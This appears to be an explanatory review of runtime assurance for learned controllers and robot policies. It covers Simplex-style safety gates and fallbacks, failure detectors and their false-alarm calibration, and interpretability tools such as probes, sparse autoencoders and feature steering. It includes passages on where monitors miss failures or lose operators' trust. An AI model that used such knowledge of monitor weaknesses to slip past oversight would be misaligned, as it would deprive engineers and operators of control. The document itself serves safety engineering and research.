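A shield starts from a model with a finite number of states and actions. For example, a car might move in whole cells and change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it is moving at two cells per step with no free cell ahead, it will crash, because even after slowing down it moves one more cell. The algorithm marks that state as hopeless. A car moving at three with two free cells ahead can at best slow to two and use up both cells, which puts it in the hopeless state, so the algorithm marks its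 current state too. The algorithm repeats this until it finds no more hopeless states, then permits only actions that avoid them all. Phan and colleagues point out that a plant with continuous speeds and positions first needs a finite approximation. If the cells are too coarse, the model may not match the plant, and finer cells bring back the problem of the grid.

With online prediction, the gate simulates the fallback from the next state to check whether that state is recoverable, rather than computing the whole set. The simulation has to stop somewhere, so the predicted path must end in a state that engineers already know will stay safe, such as a parked car. This method scales better than the grid and adapts more easily to a changing environment, because new obstacles only change the simulation. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions grow more sensitive to noise the further ahead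 they extend. A simulation that checks the path only at intervals can also miss a brief violation between checks.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking a complete plan at every step. The learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds the commands that should follow it. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the gate, then tests whether the plan is permanently safe, meaning that it breaks no limit while it runs, and none afterwards if the last command repeats forever. If the plan passes, the module stores it and executes the first command. If the plan fails, or the test takes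 too long, the module executes the next command of the last plan that passed.

When the car is 18 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the controller proposes accelerating for half a second, and the fallback adds full braking after that. This plan needs 17.35 m, so the module accepts it. Half a second later, the car is 12.75 m from the wall and moving at 11 m/s. Accelerating for another half-second and then braking would need 20.15 m, so the module rejects that plan and continues with the stored one. The braking in the stored plan needs 12.1 m, so the car stops 65 cm from the wall.

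Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, because the system starts with a safe plan, the rest of a safe plan is still safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. A module that rejected every proposal would also keep the plant safe, so they also prove a result about performance. The learned controller keeps full control provided that all its commands are recoverable, that the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and that the module always accepts that plan.

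They tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The team deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback proposed paths that crossed at step 11, and the stored plan brought the group to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

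In the second simulation, F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had compressed a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes into the networks and designed the system mainly for encounters between two aircraft. An F-16 also has to roll before it turns, so it does not follow a turn command immediately. The team set the minimum distance at 1,500 feet, three times the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision.

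| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the smaller distance is the better result because the networks alone forced large detours, while the decision module let the aircraft fly almost straight. With 15 aircraft, the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

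These results show that two unreliable controllers can form a safe system when the predictions are correct. In the aircraft study, the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them, so the study did not test incorrect predictions. Computing time could also be a problem. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Predicting one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. A slow check would not endanger the aircraft, because the stored plan continues, but the learned controller would rarely be in charge. Faster code or parallel processors could solve this.

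### Giving control back

In early Simplex designs, the fallback stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the complex controller. That is reasonable after a serious fault, but a delivery robot that brakes for a pedestrian should not need a technician to re-enable its controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the warning condition ends, from latched ones, which wait until a separate condition is met. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is latched and continues the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

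Returning control to the learned controller immediately can lead to repeated switching. Suppose the gate checks the car every half-second and blocks further acceleration at 17 m. After half a second of braking, the car is 12.6 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s. It could now accelerate for half a second and still stop before the wall, since accelerating and then braking would take only 11.2 m. But if the gate returns control and the controller accelerates, the gate has to brake again at the next check. The car stays safe, but the passengers feel every change, and the rapid switching wears out actuators.

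In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues propose two ways to decide when to return control to the learned controller. The gate can simulate the learned controller and the plant together, and return control only if no new intervention would be needed for a set number of steps. More simply, it can wait until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. When their simulated rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Neither method has to be perfect, because the gate still checks every command after the learned controller regains control.

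Waiting does not stop the controller from repeating its mistake. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the controller while the fallback is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing commands that never reach the plant, a program simulates what each would have done, and training penalises the unrecoverable ones. (Training with a filter already in place raises separate problems.)

The rover had to cross a field of 12 fixed obstacles using 32 distance sensors. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe direction and drives on. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456, which gave about 71,000 training updates. The team then tested the controller without its safety system from 1,000 other starting points, before and after retraining on these updates. Retraining cut the number of runs that reached an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised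 the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training with three million more samples helped less. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so these results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform on unfamiliar terrain. The rover also still needs its safety system, because 8 of the 1,000 runs reached an unrecoverable command even after retraining.

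The other study concerned an artificial pancreas, which automatically gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller had to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L and, above all, keep it from falling too low. The team started with a deliberately undertrained controller. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a test from 1,000 starting points without the safety system, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time, while the retrained one never did.

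The average total reward rose 2.9-fold, mostly because the runs lasted longer. A run ended when it reached an unrecoverable state, and the retrained controller's runs averaged 500 steps instead of 217. The reward per step rose by only about a quarter. The study is good evidence that retraining can repair a weak controller, but weaker evidence that it would improve a good one.

### What caution costs

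Every worst-case assumption restricts the learned controller. A gate that assumes worst-case behavior for half a second intervenes 7.35 m before the car has to brake, even if the controller was about to brake anyway. Designers can reduce this restriction by shortening the delay, checking the actual command, and using a method that finds more of the recoverable set. The four-aircraft simulation shows how much the last of these can help.

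An overly cautious override can also reduce safety if it leads people to turn it off. After measuring when pilots felt a recovery should begin, the designers of the F-16 system counted a recovery as justified only if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot suggested that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### When the model of the plant is wrong

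All four methods depend on a model of how the plant moves. Suppose the gate's model uses a braking rate of 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the gate starts the switch 17.35 m from the wall and the controller takes the worst possible action during the switch, the car hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s.

The usual response is to plan for a range of conditions. A gate designed for braking at 4 m/s² would start the switch at 20.4 m. Filters can do the same by requiring their condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. If wind or a slope can add or subtract up to 1 m/s², for example, the filter has to calculate h with a braking rate of 4 m/s² and keep the last 1 m/s² of braking in reserve. At 25 m and 10 m/s it would allow no acceleration, where the original filter allowed 2.5 m/s². Safety then holds only for disturbances up to the bound.

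Mehmood and colleagues accept that Black-Box Simplex needs an accurate model, and reply that proofs made before operation need one too. This is true, but their design depends more on the model because an unverified fallback has passed no other test, so an error in the model can let a dangerous plan through. In the robot simulation, they extended the check to cover small disturbances in position and speed, and it took about two milliseconds for seven robots with 28 variables in total. That experiment measured computing time, not how often the robots would stay safe with a wrong model.

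### Plants with many variables

The 15 aircraft had 240 variables between them, far too many for a grid-based method. Online prediction could handle them because it followed only one possible future. When the wind or the aircraft's behaviour is uncertain, the gate has to cover all possible futures, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that one existing tool for such calculations would scale to that many variables.

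Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation for plants whose equations have a suitable structure. It simulates a single system with twice as many variables, here 480, to compute a box that encloses all the plant's possible future states. The box usually also contains states that the plant cannot reach, which again makes the gate more conservative.

Some tasks have no usable equations. When a robot folds a shirt, a short list of numbers cannot describe the cloth's shape, so the gate can only apply simple limits on speed and force.

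### When stopping is not safe

For a plant that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in flight, the fallback needs a safe pattern to repeat. Fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene until the fuel runs out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that can wait longer because it coasts around another one on an ellipse with its engines off. Under the simple orbital equations they use, it needs no fuel to stay there.

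The artificial pancreas is a harder case because it can add insulin but cannot remove it. Its fallback can only stop the pump, and the insulin already in the body keeps lowering blood glucose. The gate therefore has to block the harmful dose itself, possibly well before any reading leaves the permitted range. In general, a weaker fallback can recover from fewer states, so the gate has to intervene earlier.

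Two dangers can also require opposite actions. An aircraft about to hit the ground near the edge of a forbidden zone may have to enter the zone to pull up. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may then enter the zone. Others use one fallback that takes all the dangers into account together. This can find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it is much more expensive and takes much longer to develop.

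A gate and a fallback also add parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller meets the requirements or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively.

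## Can a monitor tell that a learned controller is about to fail?

A robot can drop a cup while staying within its speed and force limits. A monitor called a failure detector can compute a score from other signals and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it raises one. How early the alarm comes also matters.

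Engineers can use written rules instead of a learned detector when they can name the quantities that matter. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu use such rules to monitor a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10° persists for about ten seconds.

When people can name the quantities that matter but sensors measure them poorly, a monitor can estimate the risk of failure. In an example from *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), the monitor estimates the risk that a landing aircraft will come too close to a vehicle moving near the runway. Even an ideal monitor will sometimes be wrong, because safe and dangerous situations can produce the same readings. The goal is therefore a cautious monitor, whose risk estimate is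 never lower than the ideal monitor's. The method learns a range for each probability in its model and calculates the highest risk those ranges allow. It needs a list of the possible states, and nobody has such a list for a cup in a robot's hand.

In research on robot policies, "failure" usually means not completing the task in the time allowed. This definition includes a robot that freezes while holding a cup, but not one that bumps into someone and still delivers the cup on time. A failure detector therefore cannot replace limits on speed and force.

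### What a detector can measure

| Signal | Sign of trouble | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the input | The camera image differs from those in successful runs | The policy copes with the new scene, or fails in a familiar one |
| Agreement within an ensemble | Separately trained networks propose different actions | All the networks learned the same mistake |
| Consistency over time | The new plan conflicts with the previous one | The robot steadily does the wrong thing |
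| Progress on the task | The video shows no movement towards the goal | The robot is merely slow |
| Hidden activations | Numbers inside the policy resemble those from failed runs | The task or the kind of failure is new |
| Predicted result of the action | A second network predicts a state that resembles failure | The prediction is wrong |

Random network distillation is one way to measure how familiar an observation is. Engineers create a network with random, fixed weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network matches the first well only on observations similar to those it was trained on, so a large gap between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar observation.

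An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to agree where training data were plentiful and to diverge elsewhere. Running five copies of a policy with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation, so many detectors sample several plans from one policy instead. However, *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing ten plans instead of one made π0, a predecessor of π0.7, about 1.5 times slower, and a variant called π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

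Unfamiliar inputs alone do not reliably predict failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that closes a box with two robots, using box sizes outside its training data. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared the images with familiar ones caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run.

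### Sentinel: erratic plans and missing progress

Agia and colleagues' own detector, Sentinel, combines two other signals, consistency and progress. They built it for diffusion policies, which generate a movement plan by refining random numbers step by step, so the same image can lead to different plans.

Sentinel's consistency check compares successive plans where they overlap. Suppose the policy plans 16 movements, executes eight and plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so they should agree. Two sound plans can still differ, because passing a bottle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new sets, which is small if both contain the same mix of left and right. It adds up these distances over the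 run, so that mild but persistent jitter also counts, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

A robot that confidently puts the cup in the wrong place passes this check. Sentinel therefore also sends the video so far to a vision-language model, a network that gives written answers to questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes an analysis that ends with "ok" or "failure". This took GPT-4o 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over. When the model received only a single image instead of the video, it classified every run of the box-closing task as a failure.

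An alarm from either half counts. In the table, each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Test | Consistency check | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, mostly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

In other simulated tests, where the policy mostly failed by consistently doing the wrong thing, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures and the combination caught 93%. Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures across all the simulated and real tasks, without any examples of failure beforehand.

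The chair test consisted of ten failed and ten successful runs. A detector that catches 75% of failures would catch all ten about 6% of the time, so the 100% result is encouraging but imprecise. The alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run. Agia and colleagues say they designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a target. Suppose they have 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of such runs. They record the highest score in each run and use the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold.

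This works because the score of a new successful run, made under the same conditions as the others, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. With n runs and a target α, engineers use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The lowest target that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for the ten successful runs that Agia and colleagues used to calibrate the chair test.

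The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

The calculation has to use each run's highest score. If engineers instead set a separate threshold for each moment, each crossed by 5% of successful runs, then with 20 independent checks 64% of successful runs would raise at least one false alarm. Several recent detectors let the threshold vary over the run, because scores are often higher during a grasp than while the arm moves through open space. They set the whole curve so that only the target share of successful runs ever crosses it.

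None of this limits how many failures the detector misses. The calibration runs were all successful, so engineers can't learn from them how high the score rises when the robot fails. A detector that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target. To bound missed failures too, engineers would need failed runs, and the bound would cover only the kinds of failure in those runs.

The bound on false alarms also no longer applies when conditions change, because a run in a new kitchen is no longer equally likely to get every rank. In the box-closing test, the three detectors that compare images had false-alarm rates between 2% and 5% with familiar boxes and 100% with unfamiliar ones. The consistency check's rate rose only from 6% to 7%, probably because it does not measure how the scene looks. Retraining the controller can also shift the scores, so engineers should recalibrate after every update.

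### Learning from failed runs

Unlike Sentinel, which needs only successful runs, SAFE also uses failed ones. A small network computes a failure score from the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action policy, the numbers the policy uses to compute its next movement. This adds less than a millisecond per decision. When Gu and colleagues plotted the activations of π0-FAST, those from failing runs gathered in one region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the activations entered this region after the robot dropped a pot.

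A detector that works on tasks it wasn't trained on would be useful, because nobody can collect failures for every instruction a household robot might receive. Gu and colleagues tested their detector, SAFE, by withholding some tasks from training. They measured the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Averaged over four simulated settings, two versions of SAFE reached 81% to 82% on the training tasks and 77% to 78% on new ones. They also ran a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In the real-robot failures they describe, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

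How well SAFE works depends on the robot policy. On new tasks, one version scored 84% with π0-FAST but 72% with OpenVLA, another policy. SAFE's output also doesn't show what is wrong, which is one reason researchers are interested in detectors built on internal features that people can name.

Training on failed runs raises a problem with labels. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, labelling every moment of the run "failure" teaches the detector that a good grasp is a bad sign. Marking the exact moment of failure by hand is slow. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a detector to find that moment from the outcome alone. One part of the training formula requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run. Another part finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average after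 it above the average before it. They tested the method on two simulated benchmarks and a real arm, and report up to 11.7 percentage points more balanced accuracy than the best earlier detector of this type. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm.)

### Combining the input with the planned action

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain what to do. FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's own encoding of the images. To measure uncertainty, it samples many plans and calculates their entropy, which is low if the plans cluster tightly, even in two separate groups to the left and right of an obstacle. Both scores have to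 stay high over a short period, so the policy can enter a strange room without an alarm if it still produces clear plans there. FIPER needs no failed runs, and because both conditions must hold, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed that of either one alone.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict whether an action will lead to failure before the robot carries it out. It first trains a detector to recognise failure in camera images. It then trains a predictor that takes the current image and the proposed movements and estimates what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be up to ten steps later. The detector's last layer scores this predicted summary, and the system raises an alarm if it detects failure in either the current or the predicted scene.

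A predictor of this kind can ignore the action, as the first predictor for the cooling plants did. Liu and colleagues checked for this by giving their predictor movements from a different run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it does use the action.

They also reran the earlier detectors on the same ten simulated household tasks, with 150 test runs for each policy. The false-alarm rates below are derived from their reported averages. "STAC" is Sentinel's consistency check without the vision-language model. The last column gives the average time between the alarm and the start of the failure, as a share of the run.

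| Detector | Policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | π0 | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| FIPER | OpenVLA | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after |
| FIPER | π0 | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| SAFE | OpenVLA | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after |
| SAFE | π0 | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |

ReAP's average lead of 8.1% is about 43 steps in a run of 535, which would be roughly two seconds if the controller issued a command every 50 milliseconds. But a language model rather than a person marked when each failure began, and the average includes only the failures that ReAP caught.

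The comparison is useful because it tested every detector on the same recordings, but ReAP's developers ran it, and their setup disadvantages some rival detectors. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time and always gives the same output for the same input, so they had to generate artificial variation for FIPER to measure. They also retrained SAFE with labels that rise gradually during a failed run. With the original labels, SAFE caught about 67% of OpenVLA's failures with 8% false alarms, but typically only when almost nine-tenths of the run was over. For most detectors, they chose among six ways of setting thresholds. Some of these do not limit false alarms over a whole run, which may explain STAC's 78% false alarm rate.

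Liu and colleagues then tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 runs per task. Balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The team recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so the experiment does not show how many failures stopping the robot would have prevented.

Detecting failures on new tasks remains difficult. When three of the ten simulated tasks were withheld from training, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68%, compared with 77% when it was trained on all ten. The other five detectors scored between 59% and 66%. All of them had the benefit of thresholds recalibrated on the new tasks.

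### What an alarm means when failures are rare

In most of these experiments, a quarter to a half of the runs failed. A deployed controller should fail much less often, so an alarm from an equally accurate monitor would be more likely to be false.

Suppose one run in 200 fails, and a detector catches 95% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 20,000 runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise 995 false alarms in the 19,900 successful runs. Only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

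A robot that does 200 runs a day would then produce about ten false alarms for each failure, and its operator may start to dismiss the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% without missing more failures. By the formula above, calibrating for that target takes at least 199 successful runs.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. If stopping always prevents the failure, it is worthwhile whenever a failure is more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That is probably true of spilling boiling water but not of dropping a plastic cup.

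### What a second detector adds

A second detector can confirm the first one's alarms or catch what it misses. The table extends the example to two detectors that each have the same rates as before and make errors independently.

| Rule | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| Alarm if either detector fires | Almost 100 | 1,940 | 5% |
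| Alarm only if both fire | 90 | 50 | 64% |

In the example, requiring both detectors to raise an alarm catches five fewer failures and removes 95% of the false alarms. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested the two halves of ReAP with OpenVLA on 75 failed and 75 successful runs. Both halves raised false alarms in six of the successful runs, compared with the two to three expected if their errors were independent. Both missed 13 of the failures, about twice the expected number. The halves share an image encoder and training data. If false alarms in the example coincided as often as they did in ReAP, about 42% of the alarms under the "both" rule would be real, instead of 64%.

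Liu and colleagues prefer to raise an alarm when either half of the monitor does, because this catches more failures and catches them earlier. In the OpenVLA test, this rule caught 62 failures and raised 21 false alarms, so about three-quarters of the alarms were correct. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only one run in 200 failed, about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct.

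It is better to combine detectors that use different evidence, as Sentinel does with its consistency check and vision-language model. Engineers could also run the two in sequence, so that a fast detector pauses the robot and a slow one checks whether the alarm warrants calling a person. At 14 seconds per answer, checking all 1,090 alarms in the example would take a little over four hours, spread over 20,000 runs. This works only if the robot can safely wait that long, which it usually can while holding a cup but not when it is halfway through pouring hot water.

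## Can people understand why the controller acts as it does?

An alarm shows that something is probably wrong with a run, but not what. People ask why a controller acts as it does when they approve it, respond to an alarm or investigate an accident. Engineers can study a controller for weeks before approving it, and accident investigators can take months, but an operator facing an alarm may have only seconds unless the plant can safely wait. In one set of robot trials described below, the alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which is long enough to read about eight words at a normal speed.

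Investigators have time to work out why a controller acted as it did, but they need records to do so. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that storing the activations (a network's internal numbers) of a single layer for 2,000 robot recordings would take about 3.5 terabytes, or some 6 megabytes per time step. Keeping the exact inputs, the version of the network and any random numbers it used takes less storage, and investigators can recompute the activations from them later. They could not do this with the InnoCube satellite's telemetry, which recorded only every other step.

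### Controllers that people can read

The most direct approach is to replace the network with a model people can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the load above 400 tons?", and each path ends in a command. To distil a network into a tree, engineers run the network in many situations and record its inputs and commands. An algorithm then finds the question that best separates the recorded commands, splits the records into groups by their answers, and repeats the process within each group.

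A decision tree trained to copy a neural network controller never matches it exactly. The tree's small errors can take the physical system into states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. Engineers can let the tree control a simulator, record what the network would have done in those states, and refit the tree with the new examples.

When the tree replaces the network as the controller, its rules are the real reason for every command. But the tree's description will sometimes be wrong if the network still issues the commands. For a cooling controller that issues a command every five minutes, if the tree matches 97% of the commands, its explanation would be wrong about nine times a day.

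A readable tree can also be slow to check. A person can follow one path of ten questions in a minute, but a tree that deep can have 1,024 endings. The inputs must also have meaningful names, because questions about individual camera pixels explain nothing to a reader. Trees therefore suit chillers better than robots that work from images.

Giving up the network may reduce performance. Luo and colleagues measured energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites compared with the hand-written rules. A distilled tree might keep much of that saving, but they did not test one.

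### Comparing a command with its alternatives

For the cooling controller, people can answer the narrower question of why it chose one command over another. To allow for prediction error, its search uses several networks for each prediction and rejects a candidate command if μ + ασ exceeds a limit, where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between their predictions, and α sets how cautious the controller is. The search applies a similar penalty for spread to the energy prediction.

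Suppose the limit on water temperature is 7 °C and α is 2. One candidate would use 300 kW, with a predicted peak of 6.9 °C and a spread of 0.1 °C. Another would use 310 kW, with a predicted peak of 6.7 °C and the same spread. The program rejects the first, although it uses less power, because 6.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 7.1 °C, which is over the limit. An operator can understand that reason at a glance. Luo and colleagues also had the networks predict average power over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers find this easier to understand than a sum that gives later energy use less weight.

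The explanation is only as reliable as the predictions. If the predictions don't depend on the command, as was often the case at first with the cooling team's predictor, the stated reason doesn't explain why the controller chose that command. Sensitivity tests like the team's, which changed one setting at a time, can reveal this problem.

Sensitivity tests are used mainly for approval, but one approval is not enough here. Luo and colleagues retrain the predictor every day, so a test passed on Monday covers only Monday's network. A program can repeat the tests automatically, but changing one setting at a time will still miss problems that appear only when two settings change together.

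### Looking inside the network

A policy that turns images directly into movements has no list of rejected candidates, so researchers can look for meaning in its activations instead. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as "the gripper holds the bowl", from the activations. The simplest kind works if the property is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is high when the property is true and low otherwise. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study this for properties relevant to a robot's actions.

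Detecting a property with a probe does not prove that the policy uses that property. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained on the robot policy π0.5 with probes trained on an untrained copy. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a positive case above a negative one (0.5 for guessing). In the part of the network that processes images and words, probes on the trained policy reached a median of 0.998. Probes on the untrained copy still reached 0.87, because the camera image and joint readings pass through the network whether or not it has learned anything.

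Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large set of directions uᵢ, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero or positive, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A layer usually represents more things than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The method is useful because, if each feature captures one thing, people can tell which things the layer is representing.

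### How MIND names features and tests the names

Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND, uses these features to detect and describe failures. For the policy OpenVLA, it turns the 4,096 activations in one layer into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. On one set of tasks with new starting positions, the activations reconstructed from the features missed 22% of the variation in the originals, so the features leave out part of what the policy computes.

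Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts before looking at any feature. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature is named after a concept if the feature fires at least 50 times, the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires (precision), and the feature fires at least 5% of the times the concept is true (recall). The name must then pass the same test on recordings that were not used to choose it, including, for OpenVLA, a task that was new to MIND.

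Suppose a feature fires on 100 frames and the gripper closes next on 93 of them. If the gripper closes next on 1,000 frames in all, the feature has 93% precision and 9.3% recall, so it passes. The feature's name is probably right when it fires, but we can infer little about what the gripper will do when it doesn't fire, unless other features with the same name cover the remaining cases.

Steering then tests whether changing a feature changes the policy's actions. The team held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Steering with random directions or other features of comparable strength raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. For the other two concepts, both about moving down, it rose from about 35% to 68% and 54%.

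This is strong evidence that the features can move the arm, although the fourteen cases cover only seven different motions, some repeated across three sets of tasks. The forced values also exceed any seen in normal operation. The test did not cover state concepts such as "bowl grasped".

The effect was reversed on π0.5. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with probes trained on labels, and conclude that it comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than from a misnamed feature. An operator who tried to correct the arm with such a feature would push it the wrong way.

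*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports steering a physical robot arm through the model's internal directions linked to speed and direction of movement, so the technique is not confined to simulators.

### Tracing an alarm to named features

For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. In the basic version, the failure score s is a weighted sum of these numbers zⱼ. The difference from the average score s̄ in successful runs therefore splits exactly into

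s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where wⱼ is the weight of each number and z̄ⱼ its average in successful runs. Suppose "bowl grasped" was active in half of the last 16 frames of a typical successful run but in none of this run's. With a weight of −3, it adds 1.5 to the score. MIND adds up these contributions by concept, and a language model turns the largest ones and the timeline into a short note.

In one OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever activated. But the largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which does little to identify the cause.

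The table compares this monitor with one that reads the raw activations. Each cell gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Setting | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three simulated task sets | 0.89 to 1.00, 3% to 5% | 0.91 to 1.00, 2% to 7% |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.991, 3% | 0.988, 6% |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid | 0.70, 13% | 0.74, 13% |
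| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.60, 0% | 0.61, 13% |

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated π0.5 result is a tie. Halving the false alarms was a small gain, since it meant roughly three instead of five in 88 successful runs. The main achievement is that naming the features did not reduce accuracy. This monitor used a tree-based score, so the exact split above does not apply to it directly.

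The physical trials consisted of only 19 attempts at placing a pot and its lid on a stove, 11 of which failed, and 22 at stacking cups, 14 of which failed. With so few attempts, the scores in the table are consistent with guessing. Ahmed and colleagues also report the best of several other monitors they had specified in advance. It caught 8 of the 11 stove failures with one false alarm in eight successful runs, but picking the best of several makes the result look better than it would on new attempts. They blame short recordings more than the number of attempts, because the operator stopped failing runs so early that only 9% to 14% of the frames showed the failure.

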